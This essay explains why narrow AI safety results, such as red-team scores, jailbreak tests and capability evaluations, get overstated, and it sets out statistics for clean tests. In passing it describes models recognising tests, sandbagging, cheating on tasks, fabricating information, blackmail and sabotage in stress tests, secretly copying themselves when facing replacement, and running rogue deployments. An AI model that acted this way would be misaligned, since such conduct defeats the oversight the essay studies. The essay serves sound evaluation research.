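# Communicating the limits of AI safety results

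## How a narrow safety result comes to be read as assurance

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and publish much of what they find. Government institutes and outside researchers also run tests. A safety result is any finding offered as evidence about an AI system's safety, such as an evaluation score, a report from people who tried to break the system, or a study of one of its safeguards. These results are nearly always narrow, covering one version of a model, under one set of conditions, with one rule for deciding what counts as harm. People deciding whether to release, regulate or buy the system have a much broader question, and they often treat the narrow result as an answer to it. This leaves them with misplaced confidence, a belief in the system's safety that is stronger or broader than the evidence supports.

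*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how a laboratory usually puts together a set of hostile prompts, scores the model's replies for harmfulness, and presents the outcome in technical reports and press releases as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Regulators have begun to treat the same evaluations as their main factual basis. A hypothetical report might say, "We found no harmful outputs in 520 test prompts." As others repeat the result, they can drop the words "in 520 test prompts."

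Suppose that sentence is based on an experiment in which a team at the company tested a near-final version of the model with 520 blunt requests for harmful help (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark that Kaur uses as a worked example). The team sent each request once, in English, with the model's safeguards switched on. A second AI model graded the replies, counting a reply as harmful only if it contained usable instructions, and found no harmful replies.

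The team's paper gives all these details in its methods section, but the abstract has room only for the sentence itself. Someone who reads only the abstract learns the count, but not the language, the grader or how blunt the requests were. The developer then includes the finding in the system card, the long technical report it publishes with a model, which covers the model's safety tests. The finding takes up one row of a table, "Harmful requests: 0.0%". The row omits the sample size of 520, so a count of zero in a small sample now looks like a measured rate.

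The communications staff write in the launch post that this is "our safest model yet, with zero harmful responses in testing". This leaves out the type of request tested and adds a comparison with earlier models that the team never made. A journalist with one paragraph for safety reports that the new model "does not produce harmful content", which presents a single laboratory result as a lasting property of the product. Finally, an official drafts a briefing from the launch post and the news story: "Testing shows that the model is safe for public use." The minister who reads it cannot tell that the seller did the testing or that nobody studied public use.

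Each writer in this chain shortened a text in a way colleagues would consider normal, and nobody lied, but the experiment still cannot support the last sentence.

### What the different tests measure

The 520 prompts are an example of only one kind of test, and a reader who confuses the kinds will misread most of them. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can answer virology questions at an expert's level or exploit a flaw in software. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, deceives a user, or ignores an instruction to stop. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls behaviour the significantly harder scientific problem, because evaluators must work out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the opportunity.

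People can also read too much danger into behaviour tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the best-known cases of models blackmailing people or sabotaging tasks come from staged stress tests. Researchers gave the model a goal, tools and a reason to break the rules, then watched what it did. The findings are real, but they do not show how models behave in ordinary use.

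In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for failures, adapting their attempts to the system they are testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the results can vary with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Two red teams can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

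A safeguard test measures how well a system's protections hold under attack. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour instead of a single answer. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety under plain requests and robustness under attack as related but separate properties. Its predecessor used the same hazards and graders in both conditions, so that the drop between them, the "resilience gap", could be reported as a separate result. The invented team tested only plain requests, so its finding has no bearing on jailbreaks, even though "zero harmful responses in testing" sounds as if it does.

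Human trials, or uplift studies, compare how people perform a task with and without the model. They address the real worry more directly than a quiz does, but each trial still covers only one task. CSIS compares two such trials. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. Because writing a protocol is different from carrying one out, anyone who quotes only one of these trials will give a lopsided account of the risk.

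Interpretability researchers look inside a model for signals that its visible answers may not reveal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports internal signs that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it and sometimes knowingly fabricated information.

All of these tests measure stand-ins for the risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from biology. No evaluator carries out a biological attack, so evaluators measure things such as whether the model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning. Any conclusion about the risk itself is an inference from those measurements, and someone has to defend it.

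### What a result depends on

Much of that inference depends on the threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. Anthropic's system card has two for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known weapon. The second covers a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon and would use the model in place of scarce specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help the first group but falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. A headline saying that the model "stays below the weapons threshold" would therefore be accurate only for the second threat model.

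Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability or its worst behaviour, and it can matter more than the choice of model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts a cybersecurity case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Another group then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and structure for a task, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when given several. An official who had read only the first figure would have badly underestimated the model, even though the report was accurate. Anthropic guards against one version of this problem by running some weapons-related tests on a variant without safeguards, since refusals would otherwise lower the scores. Those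 scores therefore describe an earlier variant and not the product on sale.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. This awareness could make a test result better or worse. A model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences. On a capability test, it might hold back or cheat.

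It is much less clear how often models behave differently because they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Evaluators therefore do not know how much to adjust a score for this effect.

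Kaur draws the general conclusion that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers sampled their prompts. Changing any of these other factors changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. The "0.0%" in the invented system card is misleading because it looks like a fact about the model alone.

### Showing that something is there, and showing that it is not

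The invented finding is a null result, meaning that the test found no harm, no dangerous ability or no difference. Null results are harder to interpret than positive ones. A single reply with usable instructions for something dangerous, if the team had reproduced it, would have shown that the model can produce such replies, but finding none in 520 replies doesn't settle whether it can.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing it sets no upper bound, because the testers may have failed to elicit an ability the model has. No principled method exists for telling this apart from a real lack of ability. They apply the same reasoning to behaviour. A "honeypot", a staged chance to do harm apparently unobserved, can catch a misaligned model, but a model that passes may have recognised the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global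 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, so most evaluations tend to underestimate that harm.

Clean tests still have some value. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, they can be evidence that people won't succeed in misusing a model. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting harm out of the model, and they fail, then attackers will probably fail too. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and they note that the evaluators' advantage largely disappears once a model's weights are public or stolen.

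Kaur objects that whether a model can ever fail in a given way is a different question from how often it does, and that a clean test can provide considerable evidence about frequency. By Kaur's calculation, when comparing a model that fails once in 100 prompts with one that fails once in 200, 520 clean replies carry about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure would. If the rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the single failure is stronger evidence than the 520 clean replies. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent trials, and it applies to real use only if they resemble what users will type.

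A modest-sized test that finds no problems is decent evidence against common harms, but close to no evidence against rare and catastrophic ones, which are the main reason governments take an interest. Anthropic says of its own audits that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and it regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

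### Where the limits get lost

Misplaced confidence in a safety result can start with the researchers who report it, the people who pass it on, or its readers. All three failures can occur in sincere work, sometimes in a single project, and each needs a different remedy.

Authors overclaim when they conclude more than their evidence supports. The invented team would have done so if its abstract had ended "the model is therefore robust to harmful requests". It could have made this claim honestly, without having worked out how little 520 prompts can show about a rare harm. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied statistical tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings lacked the statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them. The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't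 support their claims* says that developers report results that often look strong, but usually do not explain why those results indicate safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that laboratories present benchmark scores at launch as signs of safety progress, even though such scores often rise simply because models get more capable. A journalist who accurately reports an overclaim from the original source spreads the error.

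In other cases the authors state the limits and someone later removes them, as happened between the invented paper and the minister's briefing. Anthropic wrote of Fable 5.1, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", which describes the outcome of a search. An editor who shortens this to "Fable 5.1 has no critical jailbreaks" makes a claim about the model that no search could establish. Some results have no accurate short form and do not fit a summary table that allows only "pass" or "fail". On a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

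The remaining failure is the hardest to see because the text states the limits, but the reader does not take them in. Length is one obvious reason, as Anthropic's card runs to about 210 pages. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula looked at how transparent and verifiable the card for the preceding models was, but a document can do well on both counts and still leave its readers with the wrong idea. Even a short text can do this. If the official reads the team's original sentence in full, the phrase "in 520 test prompts" may well add to the reassurance, because 520 sounds like a lot of tests.

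## Writing down what a result rules out and what it leaves open

An official who finds 520 prompts reassuring is interpreting a result that the authors did not interpret. The authors are better placed to do so because they know what the prompts were like and what went untested. They can write down the test conditions, then draft one sentence on what the result rules out and one on what it leaves open.

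### Drafting the claim

The invented team might have written in its abstract that "the model is robust to harmful requests". This overclaim doesn't specify the version of the model, the kind of request or the kind of person asking. The team fills in seven items before rewriting it.

| What to name | What the invented team would write |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Giving usable instructions in reply to a request for harmful help |
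| Model version | A near-final version, not the one on sale |
| Safeguards in place | All switched on |
| Threat model | An unskilled person who asks once and gives up after a refusal |
| Elicitation effort | The plain request only, with no rewording, follow-up or jailbreak |
| Test conditions | 520 requests in English, each sent once, with a second AI model as grader |
| Assumptions | The grader recognises usable instructions, and the requests resemble what such a person would ask |

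The team can copy most of this from its methods section. The threat model is harder to write down, because the team may never have chosen one. A test that uses single blunt requests fits a casual user, and stating this makes it clear that the test has little bearing on a determined attacker. The assumptions are beliefs the team has not checked. It could check the first assumption by asking people to regrade a sample of the replies, then report how often they agreed with the machine.

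The team can now write the sentence on what the result rules out:

> If our grader is accurate and our requests are typical, the version we tested, with safeguards on, does not often give usable instructions to someone who asks for harmful help once, plainly and in English.

The other sentence covers what remains open:

> Our test does not rule out rare failures, different behaviour in the released version, or harmful replies to people who rephrase, persist, use another language or try a jailbreak.

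"Often" is a placeholder for a number the team can calculate from its 520 trials. The second sentence can't list everything the team left untested without becoming too long. It should include the items, such as jailbreaks, that readers would otherwise assume the test had covered and that might change a decision.

Professional evaluators sometimes write this way. In a September summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, says it tried to determine whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It adds that it did not verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend). Compliance and alignment are what a hurried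 reader would be most likely to infer from the results.

### The assumptions behind a clean result

The assumptions in the table are specific to one small test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list ten assumptions that apply to safety evaluations in general, and argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify them. Their companion paper covers what evaluations can and cannot do.

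They begin with the usual procedure for an existing model. Evaluators work out how the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to perform them. If it fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. That inference needs three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
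- Success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If the model could reach the same end by another path, failing the proxy shows little.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse by people, if the evaluators can outdo the attackers. For an AI system acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify them, because the system might find routes that no human has considered, or perform badly on purpose.

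The other seven assumptions concern models that do not exist yet. Developers often test for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat their absence as permission to train a larger model. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the gap between them is wide enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. Nobody can currently predict the size of that gap, and the two abilities might appear together if something else causes both. Developers would also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms, and forecast its effects accurately. An author who adds "so it is safe to continue scaling" to a finding about one model is therefore making many more assumptions, most of which have no good support.

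Barnett and Thiergart hold that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should infer anything about the model's abilities beyond the specific tests. They would still run the tests, since the results can be informative.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

The assumption about proxy tasks is an example of a more general problem with what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is something abstract that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or safety. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how the makers of language model benchmarks handle this problem. They warn that an unnoticed weak link between the tasks and the construct can lead to poorly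 supported scientific claims and policies. They also offer a checklist for benchmark developers.

For people who have to judge a claim, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University, propose three steps. The reader decides whether the claim concerns something directly measurable or a construct, states exactly what the claim is, and then asks whether the evidence supports it. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. They test three claims that someone might base on a high score:

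- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark mostly supports this.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, because GPQA covers only three sciences and has no open-ended questions.
- The model has general reasoning abilities. The benchmark largely fails to support this, since it contains no reasoning tasks from outside science.

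The score is the same in all three cases, but each claim covers a broader category than the last. The invented system card has the same fault. Its row label is "Harmful requests", but the team tested only the bluntest ones. Changing the label to "Blunt English requests, one attempt each" would be easy and would fix most of the problem.

Safety tests are especially prone to this because their names tend to be moral words. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) examine tests in which a language model reads about a situation and says what it would do, or what would be right. In one item from a widely cited benchmark of trustworthiness, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Picking the right answer is little evidence of how the model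 would act with access to email and a company's files.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that anyone who bases a claim about safety on such answers must assume that the model will behave the same way when running as an agent, with tools and a stream of real inputs, and that its behaviour carries over from the tested situations to others. They illustrate the difficulty with the first assumption using a model that is about to be replaced. The questionnaire prompt includes the news of the replacement, the fact that the model could secretly copy itself, and the question of whether it will. A working agent would have to notice the news among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and chat about other companies' models, and nobody would offer it a yes-or-no choice.

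They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains empirically open, so questionnaire answers may turn out to predict behaviour fairly well. Until someone shows that they do, researchers can claim only that the model, when asked, says it would not copy itself.

### Can a test show that a model lacks an ability?

Even the lower bound that Barnett and Thiergart draw from a successful test covers less than it seems to. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attacks are not drawn from that set, so the model might do much better or worse at them.

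Barnett and Thiergart have reasons besides weak elicitation for denying that failure sets an upper bound on a model's abilities. A model that is partly competent at each component of a dangerous task may learn the rest during use from material in front of it, so failing every component in testing doesn't guarantee that it will fail the whole task later. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Some researchers propose extra training to bring out the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people can supply examples of success, which they can't do for abilities that exceed human skill.

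These arguments show that failing a test never proves a model lacks an ability. They are less convincing when evaluators try hard to draw out the ability, measure how far the model falls short, and conclude only that it is unlikely to reach some much higher level. For the model to reach that level, the ability they failed to draw out would have to cover the whole gap. This conclusion needs a wide gap. In the cybersecurity case that Barnett and Thiergart describe, better software around the same model multiplied its score by 14, so a score slightly below a threshold would be very weak evidence that the model cannot reach it.

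METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how such a claim can work. By the account in OpenAI's system card, METR spent three weeks on the model and tentatively concluded that it was unlikely to do any of the following:

- speed up AI researchers more than tenfold
- significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, or sabotage further AI development
- carry out "rogue replication", which means acquiring resources and keeping itself running without human control

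METR added that these conclusions had some margin and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5.

The main evidence was the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR also found at least seven tasks that the model never completed, and was confident that these failures reflected real limits and not faults in the tasks. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, people who read the runs found the model reasoning about being in a test, and once identifying the exact test environment. METR accepted that a capable enough model could have undermined the evaluation,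 but judged that this would require an unlikely jump in capability beyond current models.

The report tied its conclusions to three assumptions and paired each with assertions from OpenAI, so a reader who doubts an assertion can see which part of the argument to distrust. METR assumed that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information, that there was no reason to expect a large jump in its ability to sandbag or sabotage, and that OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results. One of OpenAI's assertions was that it knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve performance, which directly addresses Barnett and Thiergart's main worry. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that this "assurance checklist" increased its confidence that the measurements were not misleading.

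Three months later, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that it had not independently verified those answers and was assuming they were true. It also tested how much its own choices mattered. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting the runs in which it had cheated as successes raised this to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and excluding seven faulty tasks as well raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. An aggressive projection of the trend reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying, so none of these choices changed the conclusion. It said it could not rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough.

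This is a kind of upper bound based on stated assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart had asked. It also depends on the distance between models' capabilities and the danger level, which has been shrinking. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not use them to set an upper bound. Later that month, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust. In both cases it still concluded that the model was probably not capable of fully automating AI research, but it had to rely on the general trend and on information from the developer. The reply to Barnett and Thiergart was strong when models were far below the danger level, but it gets weaker as they approach it, which is when governments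 most need an answer.

### "We ruled it out" and "we could not rule it out"

"We ruled it out" means the evaluators have good evidence, given their assumptions, that something is absent. "We could not rule it out" means they lack such evidence. Readers can misunderstand the second statement as either a discovery of danger or an admission that nobody found any.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a level of its safety rules with stronger security and stricter controls on weapons-related misuse. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the ability threshold requiring those protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, so "Anthropic finds that its AI can help build weapons" would have overstated the result. The move was still more than a formality, because the tests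 no longer provided the reassurance they used to.

By September 2026, Anthropic's wording was firmer on known chemical and biological weapons and still negative on novel ones. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make the first kind but not the second. "Treats as" describes a decision about precautions, which can go further than the evidence requires. The card bases its judgement about novel weapons on the model's modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and its lack of improvement on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Readers therefore know what the judgement depends on and can expect it to lapse when a later model overcomes those weaknesses.

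In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still have been low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) limits its conclusion to a four-week window. It found that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, so quoting the conclusion without its dates could mislead readers.

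In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because a warning threshold should come well before the danger. A news story that reported only one of them would mislead readers.

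METR (2026) writes of Claude Mythos 5.2, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development. This is more tentative than the verdict on GPT-5 a year earlier, which was "unlikely" with "some margin". The two verdicts aren't directly comparable, though, because the earlier one was about a tenfold speed-up rather than full automation. The 2026 summary dates its observations to September 23 and refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. In that assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement and can't check much of it.

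When evaluators report that they "could not rule out" a danger, the release can go ahead if the burden of proof is on them to demonstrate danger, but not if it is on the developer to demonstrate safety. Barnett and Thiergart put the burden on developers, and would let regulators halt development when a developer's assumptions lack adequate justification. The case for this is that a catastrophe can't be undone, tests miss things, and developers have more money and better access than outside auditors.

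One objection is that nobody knows how to prove an advanced AI system safe, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban. Barnett and Thiergart's analysis partly supports this, since they think developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions on their list. Supporters of a ban may not mind, but anyone who wants a workable release rule needs a standard less demanding than proof.

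*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", which requires evidence for a claim and lets people rely on the claim only as far as that evidence supports it. How much evidence is enough depends on how severe an error would be, whether people could reverse it, and what alternatives exist. The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and of its known limits, and whoever deploys the system must justify applying that evidence to the local setting. Under this division, the invented team must give the official its two bounded sentences, and the official must find out whether the public will ask once, bluntly and in English.

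## Calculating what a clean test supports

The hypothetical team can replace "often" in its claim with a number, using algebra that medical statisticians have relied on since the 1980s.

### The upper bound after zero failures

Suppose the model fails on a fixed share *p* of requests like those in the test, so each request has a 1 − *p* chance of passing. If the requests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a clean run very unlikely. By convention, the team rejects any *p* that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. It finds the highest *p* that survives by setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving:

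*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 520 requests, this upper bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. When *n* is above 30 or so, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and here it gives 0.58%.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero. But the test can't rule out a rate of 0.57%, which would mean about 5,700 failures in a million similar requests. The 95% describes the method. If many teams calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. The team can write that its model gives usable instructions in reply to "fewer than 6 in 1,000 such requests (no failures in 520; 95% confidence)".

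Reports of an upper limit should include the confidence level because it changes the number. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which evaluates models on mathematics problems they almost never get wrong, gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate when there are no failures in a million trials. The rule of three would give 0.0003%. The higher figure matches a two-sided 99% interval, so the two figures differ only in the convention used.

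The team can also use the formula before testing to calculate how likely a bad model is to pass. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of a clean run on 520, and the team would need 2,995 requests to bring that below 5%. The largest of eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and such a model would still pass it 12% of the time. For a model that fails once in 100 requests, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

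### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's belief that a model is risky. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result if the model is risky divided by the chance of one if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds.

If a risky model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, the risky model has a 59% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts and the acceptable model has a 77% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, so after a clean run, someone who started at even odds should lower their probability that the model is risky only from 50% to 44%. If the failure rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability should fall to about 7%.

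This is why a clean result can outweigh a single failure when the harm is common. If the risky rate is one failure in 100, the team should see about five failures in 520 prompts. Seeing none or only one would be surprising, so in Kaur's comparison at this rate, both results favour the safer model. A single failure counts against the model only if the risky rate is below about one in 375, and it becomes stronger evidence than a clean result only below about one in 750. At one in 100,000, the failure provides 266 times as much evidence as a clean result, because a clean run is almost certain with either model.

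The number of trials needed for a given shift in the odds therefore grows as the harm gets rarer, and eventually exceeds what any laboratory can run. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the maximum. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm is rarer than about one in 72,000, so a laboratory facing a harm that rare needs other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not say that weapons-related misuse falls below this boundary, since nobody has good figures for how often it happens. The boundary also depends on the grader, since a stricter one that counts borderline replies as failures raises the measured rate and may make a harm common enough to test for.

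These calculations produce a ladder of claims, with the number of clean trials each one needs:

| Claim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
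| The odds shift tenfold towards safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold towards safety | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. With 520 prompts, the hypothetical team can claim a tenfold shift for a harm rate of one in 100, but for a rate of one in 1,000 it can claim only the upper bound.

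In this table, "safety" means only that the harm rate is half the rate in question. A tenfold shift in the first column therefore means that a failure rate of one in 200 has become much more plausible relative to one in 100. One failure in 200 might still be far too many for a product with millions of users, so an author who uses the table should state both rates.

The harm rates in the table are assumptions, and Kaur admits that published figures for leading models are sparse. The table also covers only prompts that the testers fixed in advance. When testers adapt their attempts as they go, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often they succeed against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's made-up example, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failure shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable. Producing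 the same shift with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones learns less from five failures than the first team learns from one. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the team sends, because counting each message as a trial would greatly inflate the evidence.

### What to publish with the number

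Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries for each category of harm. In shortened form, it asks for:

- the harm, the threat model and the method of elicitation
- what counts as one trial, the number of trials and failures, and the number of replies per prompt
- how strongly outcomes on related prompts go together
- the 95% upper bound, with and without an allowance for related prompts
- the smallest effect the test was meant to detect, chosen beforehand, and its chance of detecting it
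- how often the same method succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and against an acceptable one
- how closely the prompts resemble real use, and whether the result holds for reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks
- the strongest claim on the ladder that the test supports
- whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable clean test to settle

The hypothetical team could fill in the first two entries from its methods section. It has never run its prompts on a model known to give harmful help, so it can't show that the prompts would detect such a model.

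Published reports leave out even basic information. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one harm measure with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how outcomes on related prompts were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and its newest document dates from May 2025, so it can't show whether system cards have improved since then.

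Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, one of the nine, shows why the counts need a clear unit. Four of 328 prompts drew a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful replies. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per reply, which matters most to users because they receive individual replies.

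### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

The formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers usually start from a modest number of templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse the others from the same template. If each of the invented team's templates produced 25 prompts, and all 25 always got the same outcome, the team would effectively have run about 21 trials, and its upper bound would be 13%.

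Real families are less uniform than that. Survey statisticians correct for correlation within families by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the family size and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as roughly 150 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 2%. This is good enough for a quick check, but Kaur recommends calculating the published bound with a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

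A clean test makes the correlation harder to estimate, because if every prompt passed, the results don't vary. The team would have to use an estimate from an earlier model that sometimes failed, or assume a high value and say so.

### From test prompts to real requests

Applying a bound on the failure rate to real users also requires assuming that their prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose the model fails only when people write in Portuguese. An English test would find no failures, however large it was, and the failure rate in real use would depend on how many people write in Portuguese.

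A team could assume that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The real failure rate would then be at most ten times the bound, or 5.7%. The invented team can't honestly assume this, because its test was entirely in English and contained no follow-up messages, so the assumption would hold only if the same were true of real use.

The public benchmarks have a similar problem. When Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds version validity to what evaluators must settle before making a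 claim about reliability. The invented team tested a near-final model, so it also needs a reason to think the released model behaves the same way.

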